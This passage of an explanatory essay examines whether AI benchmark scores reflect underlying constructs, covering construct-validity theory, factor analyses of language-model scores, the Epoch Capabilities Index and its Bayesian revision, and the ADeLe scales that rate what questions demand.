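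For a benchmark that no model has taken, the program still has to use something like the text of the questions to find features they share with old ones. So it also relies on an assumption about what tasks have in common, but its users may not know what that assumption is or when it will fail. The program could be relying on an incidental feature, like an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them.

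The program may also go wrong when a developer changes how it trains its models. Suppose past models with high coding scores also had high mathematics scores because their developers trained them on both subjects. The program would learn to predict one score from the other. If a developer then trained a model on coding alone, the program might wrongly predict that the model's mathematics score would rise too.

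A predictor of benchmark scores might help researchers find a construct. If it could summarize each model in three numbers without losing accuracy, researchers would have good reason to ask what those numbers represent.

### Scores that vary together

A variable shared by two benchmarks implies a particular correlation between their scores. For example, suppose one variable correlates 0.8 with scores on benchmark A and 0.5 with scores on benchmark B, and nothing else links the two. Then A and B should correlate 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If they correlate 0.7, the shared variable doesn't fully explain their correlation.

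But a correlation of 0.4 would not prove that the variable exists, because benchmarks can correlate without one common cause, for instance if they draw on overlapping sets of many small skills. This objection does not refute the second premise, which is only that fewer variables *may* account for the scores. The premise is a reason to look for common causes, but it does not guarantee that there are any.

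Correlations also don't show what a shared variable is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine someone who builds an intelligence test with seven parts. Four parts, on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities, correlate with each other. The other three, which include reaction time and dividing a line in half, correlate little with any of the parts. He concludes that intelligence is skill with words. He then learns that people with low scores express themselves badly, fall for bad arguments and misread complicated directions, which seems to fit. But a block-arranging test with mimed instructions turns out to depend strongly on the same factor.

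He was right about the original correlations, but only a test without words could show that he had misidentified their cause. Someone who extracts a variable from twenty text benchmarks and calls it "reasoning" could make the same mistake.

### Whether AI has the laws

Mass is so useful because it appears in the laws of collisions, springs and balances. Psychology has looser examples. The MMPI, a personality questionnaire, has a scale based on hospital patients whom doctors had diagnosed as "asocial and amoral". Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors thought they were unafraid of mental patients. Cronbach and Meehl think that any clinician who knew the questionnaire would have guessed these results, even though it is hard to describe any behaviour that the hunters and actors share. The example is weaker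 than it looks because they give no figures for how often clinicians guess such results correctly.

Nguyen argues that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has few theories that extend reliably beyond the settings in which researchers developed them. The theory of gravity explains both why a stone falls and why the Moon stays in orbit. By comparison, the known regularities of deep learning are mostly local, such as the tendency of networks to forget old material when retrained on new data.

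Nguyen allows some exceptions. Theories of extremely wide networks predict how the best learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training, changes with model size. Scaling laws predict the loss at the end of training from model size and the amounts of data and computation, and they have held across many orders of magnitude. But neither directly predicts a benchmark score.

So the third premise is true, but it may describe an advantage that AI researchers can't have. The lack of known laws is only moderate evidence that none exist, because few people in AI have worked in a way that would find them. According to Nguyen, researchers usually start from a result they can reproduce and explore from there, rather than testing a prediction derived from a theory.

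AI developers have done very well without theory. Nguyen distinguishes conceptual rigour (clarity about terms), epistemic rigour (establishing knowledge) and operational rigour (making systems perform reliably). Aircraft designers test designs that theory already constrains, but Nguyen thinks that in AI, testing substitutes for theory. Developers keep the methods that raise a benchmark score and drop the rest, which works even if nobody knows what the benchmark measures. Earlier programs that followed explicit rules were easier to understand but performed poorly outside narrow settings.

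This history is a good reason to doubt that searching for constructs would raise scores. Someone who only wants a higher score next year should perhaps spend the money on a larger training run. But predicting scores is a different task, and it can become harder when test results feed back into development, because developers may find ways to raise a score that don't improve anything else.

Nguyen also thinks the priority reverses for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on their designers' values or for the benefit of humanity. Developers need to know what a powerful system will avoid doing in untested conditions, and good benchmark results are not enough to establish this. A quantity that predicted behaviour in new conditions would be much more useful for this than for winning a place on a leaderboard.

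### The record of other sciences

The fourth premise has support from outside physics. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. If they hadn't agreed, psychologists would have thrown the test out, as they had thrown out reaction time. But by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three of his teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists trusted the test and looked for another explanation, such as poor study habits. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to how thermometers replaced touch.

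The comparison with thermometers is too generous to the test. People came to trust thermometers because using them made other findings more regular, such as the melting points of different samples of the same material, and physicists eventually explained why they worked. A psychologist who trusts a test over three teachers could be right, or could be protecting a bad test from the evidence. As a safeguard, Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who changes a theory or a test after a failed prediction to check the new version on fresh data.

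The larger problem is that we remember the successes. Researchers who believed in caloric also revised their theories and measurements in turn, and they ended up with a substance that doesn't exist. Nobody has a list of every quantity scientists have proposed, so we can't work out how often the method succeeds. Even in psychology, where the idea of construct validity has been in use for seventy years, few researchers carry out the tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*. Schimmack argues that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

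AI researchers also have to study systems that keep changing. Nguyen argues that words like "intelligence" change their meaning in response, unlike "mass" and "charge".

Still, Freiesleben points out that researchers can easily give the same language models more and more tasks, whereas it is hard to get the same thousand people to sit fifty tests. The four premises don't make success likely, but they seem strong enough to justify a search when the data are this easy to collect.

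### Three accounts of a valid measure

Researchers looking for constructs would also need to know when they had found one. Psychologists and philosophers have given three main accounts of what makes a test a valid measure of a construct.

Cronbach and Meehl answer that the test must fit into the web of laws that gives the construct its meaning, which they call a nomological network. At least some of these laws must involve observations. Physicists use quite different methods to measure the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, but they can call both "temperature" because their theory connects the two.

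Suppose the test that predicts sweaty palms correlates 0.50 with them, and somebody claims it measures proneness to anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news of a failed exam. But the test also correlates 0.45 with how tense a student's friends think he is, 0.55 with how much his thinking suffers from painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The test barely correlates with the career he is aiming for. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition.

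The network can also help estimate how much of a test's variation comes from the construct. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a practical puzzle that requires some invention, then roughly 0.60² = 36% or more does reflect creativity. So creativity's share seems to lie between 36% and 84%.

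It can be easy to build a network that implies known facts but is useless. Hempel describes a mock theory of learning that consists of some known facts about learning, the axioms of an unusual geometry in unexplained terms, and a rule that if the axioms hold, then so do the facts. Cronbach and Meehl can exclude this theory because they accept a new construct only if it leads to new laws that observation confirms, or reduces the number of laws needed for the old predictions.

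Samuel Messick and Michael Kane gave a different answer, which Freiesleben calls the inferential account. They asked whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Suppose a company picks a language model to fill in tax forms because of its score on a reasoning benchmark. The company assumes that the score would be similar on other questions of the same kind, that those questions require reasoning, and that better reasoning means fewer mistakes on tax forms. Each of these assumptions needs its own evidence. The same score could be good evidence for choosing a homework tutor but poor evidence for choosing a tax assistant. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a score as part of its validity.

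The third answer is the causal account, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) defend in *The Concept of Validity*. On this account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores. Among young children, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. But shoe size is not a measure of reading ability, because reading ability doesn't affect shoe size.

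### The case of reasoning

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account to the causal one because researchers have little evidence that abilities like reasoning exist inside language models. He objects that Messick and Kane say little about what the construct is. Asking whether inferences from a reasoning score are sound doesn't help much if researchers disagree about what "reasoning" means. He notes that Kane himself relied on nomological networks for theoretical constructs.

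Freiesleben illustrates the network account by starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Reasoning tasks include continuing a sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?), solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. Researchers would first write down how reasoning should relate to these tasks and to other capabilities. They would then build a benchmark for each task and check that two independent benchmarks for the same task give similar results. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores.

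Even then, the researchers could not yet claim to have measured reasoning. The theory implies that reasoning scores should correlate with working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) but not with emotional intelligence. They would have to check both predictions across many models.

Freiesleben cites some evidence that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. This may be because the benchmarks are bad or because the human theory doesn't apply to language models. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because people in AI have only recently begun to validate them carefully. That is a sensible first step, but someone who always blamed the benchmarks would never find out that the theory was wrong. The prediction about emotional intelligence also looks doubtful for a mixed group of large and small models, since the large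 ones may well do better on both.

Freiesleben knows that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models. He starts with it because people who hear that a model can reason will assume the same things about it that they would about a person who can reason. That is a good reason to use the human theory when deciding whether to say that a model reasons, but a weaker one when looking for quantities that predict models' scores, because the best predictors might not match any ability we have named in humans.

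Borsboom would object that no amount of correlation is enough. Freiesleben replies that any causes will produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least necessary. He adds that even without such causes, a good fit would partly justify describing models in the language of human psychology.

A causal realist can reasonably reply that if nothing in the models causes the pattern of correlations, we have little reason to expect it to continue in the next model, whose scores we want to predict. She can also deny that reasoning has to be an identifiable part of the network. Temperature is not a part of a gas, but raising it increases the pressure in a closed container. Reasoning could likewise depend on the whole network, so failing to find a separate mechanism for it would not show that it doesn't exist. Finally, the difficulty of proving that an attribute exists is a problem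 of evidence and doesn't settle what it means to measure the attribute.

The realist also has a problem. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom and colleagues argue that a model of the differences between people does not by itself support causal claims about any one person. For example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who hurries will probably make more than usual. Similarly, a variable that explains why one language model scores higher than another may not predict what will happen if a developer changes one of them.

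But developers can do experiments on language models that psychologists can't do on people. They can make two identical copies of a model, train one on sequence puzzles, and see whether it also gets better at syllogisms and planning. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check for coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, that supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the score goes up, that counts against the test. If the trained copy improved only at sequence puzzles, the realist could still say that the training had changed a narrow skill and left reasoning alone. For the experiment to test her view fairly, she would have to say beforehand what kind of training should change reasoning itself.

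## A general capability inferred from benchmark scores

The simplest theoretical construct proposed for AI is general capability, a latent variable with a single value for each model. Researchers propose it because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. For example, a model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at coding too.

Epoch AI measured the strength of this tendency across 17 benchmarks (15, according to its description of the method), chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. For each pair it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a mathematics benchmark predicts the order of models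 on a coding benchmark almost as well as another coding benchmark does.

Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on which models were tested. New models do better than old ones at nearly everything, so benchmark scores tend to correlate when the models span many years. Suppose four old models and four new ones are tested on two benchmarks, and every new model beats every old one on both. Within each group, the models ranked 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th on one benchmark rank 2nd, 4th, 1st and 3rd on the other. The rank correlation is 0 within each group but 0.76 across all eight models.

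Real benchmarks differ a lot in the range of models they cover. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has results on its tasks for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench has results only for models released since December 2024, so there is more room for disagreement about their order.

### Components and factors

Statisticians have two main ways to turn a table of correlated scores into a few variables. The percentages in this table are invented:

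| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 45 | 72 | −3 |
| B | 20 | 55 | 60 | −3 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 66 | −3 |
| D | 40 | 65 | 78 | +3 |
| E | 50 | 75 | 84 | +6 |

Each pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of their variance as possible. We first have to put the benchmarks on the same scale, since 10 points mean more in reading than in maths. The scores on each benchmark are equally spaced, so we can count steps from the benchmark's average. Model A is two steps below average in maths, one below in coding and average in reading, for a total of −3. Because the three correlations are equal, the best weights are equal too, so the totals in the last column are the first principal component.

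The component captures 80% of the variance. If we rescale the scores on each benchmark to have a variance of 1, the total is 3, and the component's variance is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. Even for three unrelated benchmarks the figure would be 33%, since each makes up a third of the total. The component also loses some information. A, B and C all get −3, although A is the worst at maths, B at reading and C at coding.

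Factor analysis fits the linear version of the thesis, x = Lf + e, to the rescaled scores. With a single shared factor F, each benchmark has one weight λ_b, called its loading, and an error that belongs to it alone:

x_b = λ_b F + e_b.

The correlation between two benchmarks is again the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.837 give the correlation of 0.70 (0.837 × 0.837 = 0.70). The factor then accounts for 70% of the variance, and the other 30% is specific to each benchmark. The principal component accounts for more of the variance, 80%, because it is a weighted sum of the scores and so includes some of their errors.

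With three benchmarks, three loadings can reproduce nearly any three positive correlations, so the perfect fit is not evidence that the factor exists. Ten benchmarks make a much better test because ten loadings have to reproduce 45 correlations.

### Three factors or one

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, and he proposed a single variable, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first principal component typically captures 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores.

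*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), mentioned earlier, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. The analysis produced factors for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. It was exploratory, meaning that the researchers used the correlations between scores to group tasks into factors.

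The three factors were correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that comprehension accounted for a third of the variance that the tasks shared, and that it correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. A more general capability could therefore underlie all three. However, the analysis used 29 models, which is very few for sorting 27 tasks into groups.

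Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify the factors in advance and check whether the correlations fit. Research on human intelligence led them to expect a general factor and some narrower ones. They found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and one narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

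Krakauer reports that the researchers preferred to call the general factor achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlations between benchmarks would look the same in either case, since a model could score well on all 12 because it had learned a great deal.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a more recent analysis, also found one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the company Artificial Analysis. The researchers used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than it would in random data. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They treat this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same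 thing, and offer a new set of more basic cognitive tasks.

The two larger samples thus favour one dominant factor over three. But in all these studies, the researchers estimated the factors from the same scores the factors then explained. The factors therefore summarise the scores, which doesn't address the first two of the four tests. The results have some bearing on the third, because a dominant factor appeared again in a different collection of models.

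These studies may not all have found the same factor. Psychologists have checked this in people by giving the same subjects several sets of tests that different teams had built independently, and the *g* from one set correlated above 0.95 with the *g* from another. AI researchers could similarly divide the benchmarks into two sets with no questions or authors in common, estimate a factor from each, and check whether the models rank in the same order on both. That would be closer to comparing two independent measurements of the same quantity than anything in these studies.

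### Whether general ability suppresses specialised abilities

Krakauer thinks the general factor in AI models has obscured more specialised abilities and is now becoming less dominant relative to them. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the entries were missing. Only 19 models had complete scores on his five main benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The first principal component captured 90% of the variance in these scores.

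He then subtracted this component from the scores and correlated what was left. MATH now correlated 0.59 with GPQA, and GSM8K correlated 0.53 with HumanEval. But seven of the ten correlations were negative, including one of −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA. Krakauer infers that the general factor masks two specialised abilities, reasoning and execution, and describes this as "general intelligence suppressing specialized intelligences".

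Subtracting the first component would have produced most of the negative correlations anyway. The remainders for each model have to roughly cancel out, so a model that is above its general level on one benchmark must be below it on another. In the invented table, model A's total of −3 is an average of −1 per benchmark. Subtracting this from its scores of −2, −1 and 0 leaves −1, 0 and +1. Doing the same for the other models gives every pair of benchmarks a correlation of −0.5, even though one factor with independent errors fits the table perfectly. With five benchmarks that have nearly equal weights, as Krakauer's do, the average correlation has to be about −0.25, and his was −0.24.

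The two clusters are more interesting because correlations of 0.59 and 0.53 go against this tendency. They would be worth looking for again in a sample of more than 19 models.

His evidence that the general factor is weakening is also thin. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among the four newest models, which include the first ones trained to reason at length before answering. But Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Newer models also score near the top of the older benchmarks. When nearly every model scores 90%, the small differences are mostly noise, so correlations fall even if abilities have not become more specialised.

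Krakauer's paper is more useful as a reply to Epoch AI's warning about time. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores by release date, then analysed how far each model scored above or below it. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance. So in this sample, models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others. Release date explains part of the general factor, but apparently not most of it.

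### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis works best on a full table of scores, which AI researchers rarely have. They seldom test new models on old, easy benchmarks, and old models would score zero on new, hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts old and new models on one scale despite the missing scores. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad underlying capability rather than specific skills.

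Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

**score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))**

- C_m is the capability of model m, which is the number that Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

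A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This is the Rasch model with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In terms of the thesis, Q_m is a single number, the model's capability, and two numbers, the benchmark's difficulty and slope, determine each curve f_b.

A model with a single capability number can still score very differently on different benchmarks. Before a recent revision of the index, Epoch AI's data gave one version of GPT-5 mini an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of a high-school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. An average of old scores can't produce such different scores.

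### How overlapping results fix the scale

We can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if a third model was tested on a benchmark from each. Suppose every slope is 0.1. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. The third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the third model's capability is 2/0.1 = 20 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and, by the same reasoning, 20 points below the hard benchmark's. The two difficulties are therefore 40 points apart. A model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, so the old and new models are also 40 points apart.

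In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, and different links give conflicting answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the original method, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Its program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The program is not given release dates or the amount of computation used in training.

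The method is weakest for new, hard benchmarks. If every model scores close to zero, the benchmark could be either slightly or far too hard for today's models. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

Even perfect data would not determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and therefore the predicted scores too. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as makers of thermometers assigned numbers to freezing and boiling water. Setting these anchors doesn't establish whether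 the points between and beyond them are equal steps.

The index depends less than an average does on the choice of benchmarks. Replacing easy benchmarks with hard ones lowers an average but should hardly move the index, because the estimated difficulties of the benchmarks account for the lower scores. The index still depends on the mix of subjects. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. They would need results for individual questions to fix this, and many benchmarks come only with an overall score.

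### One prediction by hand

Epoch AI gives the same difficulty, 145.4, to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. But WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 is at 150 by definition, so it is 4.6 points above both. The predictions are:

- WeirdML: 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.368)) = 59%.
- ARC-AGI: 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)) = 72%.

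A model with an ECI of 160 should score 76% on WeirdML and 96% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is the steeper benchmark, since going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ECI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates models well if they are close to its difficulty, but it soon becomes too easy as models improve.

The calculation also works in reverse, from scores to capability. Suppose a new model scores 70% on both benchmarks. Its WeirdML score implies a capability of 156, and its ARC-AGI score implies 149. The fitted estimate falls between the two. Other things being equal, it is closer to 149, because ARC-AGI is the steeper benchmark and a few lucky answers there change the estimate much less.

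Either prediction requires the benchmark's slope and difficulty, which Epoch AI gets from the scores of models that have already taken it. The index can therefore forecast a new model's score on an old benchmark, but it can't by itself forecast scores on a benchmark that no model has taken.

### The Bayesian revision

In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (November 2026), Álvarez and Barry announced a new way of fitting the index that keeps the same formula. The old method looked for the single best set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. The new one starts with a very wide range of possible values and works out how probable each combination is, given the scores. A model's ECI is now the average of its probable values, and Epoch AI publishes it with a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold.

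This makes it easier to compare two models. Before the revision, Epoch AI put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (range 142.6 to 147.3) and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (range 145.3 to 148.5). The ranges overlap, but we can't work out from them alone how likely o3 is to be better, because both estimates depend on the same benchmark difficulties and may be too high or too low together. The Bayesian program produces thousands of complete sets of plausible values, so we can count how often o3 scores higher.

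The scores of the two anchor models have no uncertainty, because Epoch AI fixes them at 130 and 150 in every set. The range for any other model describes its position relative to the anchors.

The revision also changes how the method treats noise. The expected error is largest for scores near 50% and shrinks towards 0 and 100%. Epoch AI models this with a beta distribution, which can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 100%, so it first changes such scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. The beta distribution depends on the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%, so treating a perfect score as 99.9% can give a different result from treating it as 99.99%, though no test of a hundred questions could distinguish the two. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the index. Epoch AI limits the problem somewhat by including a model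 only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

A Bayesian range can still be misleading because it shows how uncertain a model's capability is only on the assumption that one number can describe it. If a model is excellent at coding and poor with images, its range may be narrow even though no single value would predict its scores well.

### Tests on new results

Epoch AI finds that the index correlates strongly with the benchmarks in its collection, with a median correlation of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. But it calculates the index from these same benchmarks, so a correlation is almost guaranteed. The first of the four tests excludes this kind of circularity.

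Ho and colleagues ran a better test using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using a random 60% of the models for which METR had published one, and checked it on the other 40%. They report an R² of 0.85. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every model.

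They then tried to predict time horizons from single benchmarks. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had too few models in common with METR's data. The median R² for the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real programming problems, did worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath, at 0.97, and five other benchmarks had a higher R² than the index. But none of the six shared more than 13 models with METR's data, and a high R² is much easier to get with so few.

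On this result, the index does fairly well on the first two tests. Nobody used time horizons to estimate it, and it predicted them better than most single benchmarks did. The evidence is limited, though. The index had only about twice as many models as those six benchmarks, so the 40% kept for checking amounts to roughly ten models. These were also a random mixture of old and new models. Because capabilities and time horizons have both grown steadily, release dates alone might have predicted the time horizons quite well. A more informative test would fit the line on models released up to some date, predict the time horizons of later ones, and compare the index with release date as a predictor.

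Ho and colleagues also compared predicted with actual benchmark scores. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These scores were part of the fit, so the figures measure how well one number summarises known results. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues suggest that Anthropic has concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

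They accept that capability is not really one number, and cite an analysis by their colleague Greg Burnham that found a second principal component, which he called "Claudiness". Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160. The separate indices should predict performance in their subjects better than the general index does, but they require a longer Q.

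The fourth test is harder to apply because nobody can adjust C_m directly, but a developer can train models with the same recipe but more computation. Ho and colleagues studied three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. On average, ten times as much computation added about 0.39 to capability on their scale, where the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56. They couldn't explain why the figure for the third family was clearly lower than for the other two.

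This is some evidence that capability responds to an intervention in a regular way. But extra computation probably improves many things in a model at once. If a model's mathematics, coding and reading all improved for separate reasons, its estimated capability would rise in the same way.

### Predicting new tasks from components

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) approach the second test with what they call observational scaling laws. Researchers usually find a scaling law by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead use models that have already been released. They summarise each model by a few principal components of its scores on standard benchmarks, then fit a curve relating these components to scores on a new task. Unlike the Epoch index, their method also assumes a relationship between training computation and capability.

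The invented table can illustrate such a prediction. Suppose A, B and C each score 10% on a new task, and D scores 50%. The component is −3 for the first three and +3 for D. A logistic curve through these points has a slope of about 0.37, since σ(−0.37 × 6) is about 10%. Model E has a component of +6, three above D, so we can predict that E will score σ(0.37 × 3), or about 75%, without running it on the new task. A straight line would give 70%, so the choice of curve matters a little here and would matter more for a model further above D.

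The forecast could fail if the new task depended mostly on mathematics. C is much better at maths than A, so it might score 25% on the new task where A scored 5%, even though the first component is −3 for both. A second component could capture this difference, which is a reason to use several, but each extra component adds numbers to estimate from the same few models. With five models and one new task, we could soon fit the known scores perfectly and still be wrong about E.

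## Abilities defined by what tasks demand

Factor analysts and Epoch AI start from a table of scores and infer a few variables from it. Researchers can instead start by deciding what kinds of demands questions might place on a model, then rate each question on each kind before looking at which questions a model answers correctly. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand it can handle. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is two levels too low.

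The ratings depend only on the questions, so unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, this method can cover a benchmark that no model has taken.

The main attempt to define abilities by what tasks demand is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues posted as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. It applies the ability-oriented evaluation that co-author Hernández-Orallo has long advocated.

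### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities: attention, understanding text, expressing ideas, forming abstractions, understanding other minds, logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning, and three kinds of metacognition (picking out relevant information, monitoring one's own thinking, and knowing what one does and doesn't know). Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life.

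The last two scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. One is atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or online. The other is volume, which increases with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. If a model adds two numbers correctly 95% of the time, it will get all the sums right in an exercise of ten only about 60% of the time, although each sum is no harder.

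A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to 5+ and has a written rubric that describes each level and gives three example questions for it. The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. According to the supplement to the published paper, a group of 10^l people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who can answer a question at level l. That means a group of 100 people for level 2 and 10,000 for level 4.

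The researchers took 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate each one on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. They call the annotated collection ADeLe. To check the ratings, five people independently rated a sample of questions, then discussed their ratings to reach a consensus. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good.

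### One question and one model

One of the questions is about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o gave the question a 5 for knowledge of applied science (which includes medicine), a 4 for knowledge of natural science, a 3 for logical reasoning, and a 0 for both spatial reasoning and understanding other minds.

Now take Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. To measure its knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science. This excludes the question about the 58-year-old man, since a model might fail it for lack of medical knowledge. They had 3,785 questions left. They plotted the share that Llama answered correctly at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so that is Llama's ability on this scale. (Strictly, they define ability as the area under the curve, which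 is almost the same number if the model gets nearly all the easiest questions right.)

An ability of 4.3 means that Llama should answer somewhat more than half of the level 4 questions correctly, and a much larger share of the level 2 questions.

An ability score depends less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 questions right. If someone copied each level 5 question 500 times, its percentage would fall below 40%. But it would still get the same share right at each level, so its ability score would stay at 4.3.

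The supplement gives a simple formula for turning abilities back into a prediction. On each scale, the model's chance is σ(ability − demand), where σ is the same logistic function as in the Epoch index. In this table, only the ability of 4.3 is real:

| Scale | Demand | Ability | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 4 | 4.3 | 57% |
| Applied science | 5 | 4.5 | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.0 | 73% |

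The formula then combines the chances, for example by taking their geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. Here, that gives 54%. (The full version uses all 18 scales and unguessability.) If the model's ability in applied science were only 1, its chance on that scale would be 2%. The geometric mean would fall to 20%, but an ordinary average would still be 44%. The lower figure seems more realistic because a model usually can't make up for missing medical knowledge by reasoning well.

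### Why other models don't affect the result

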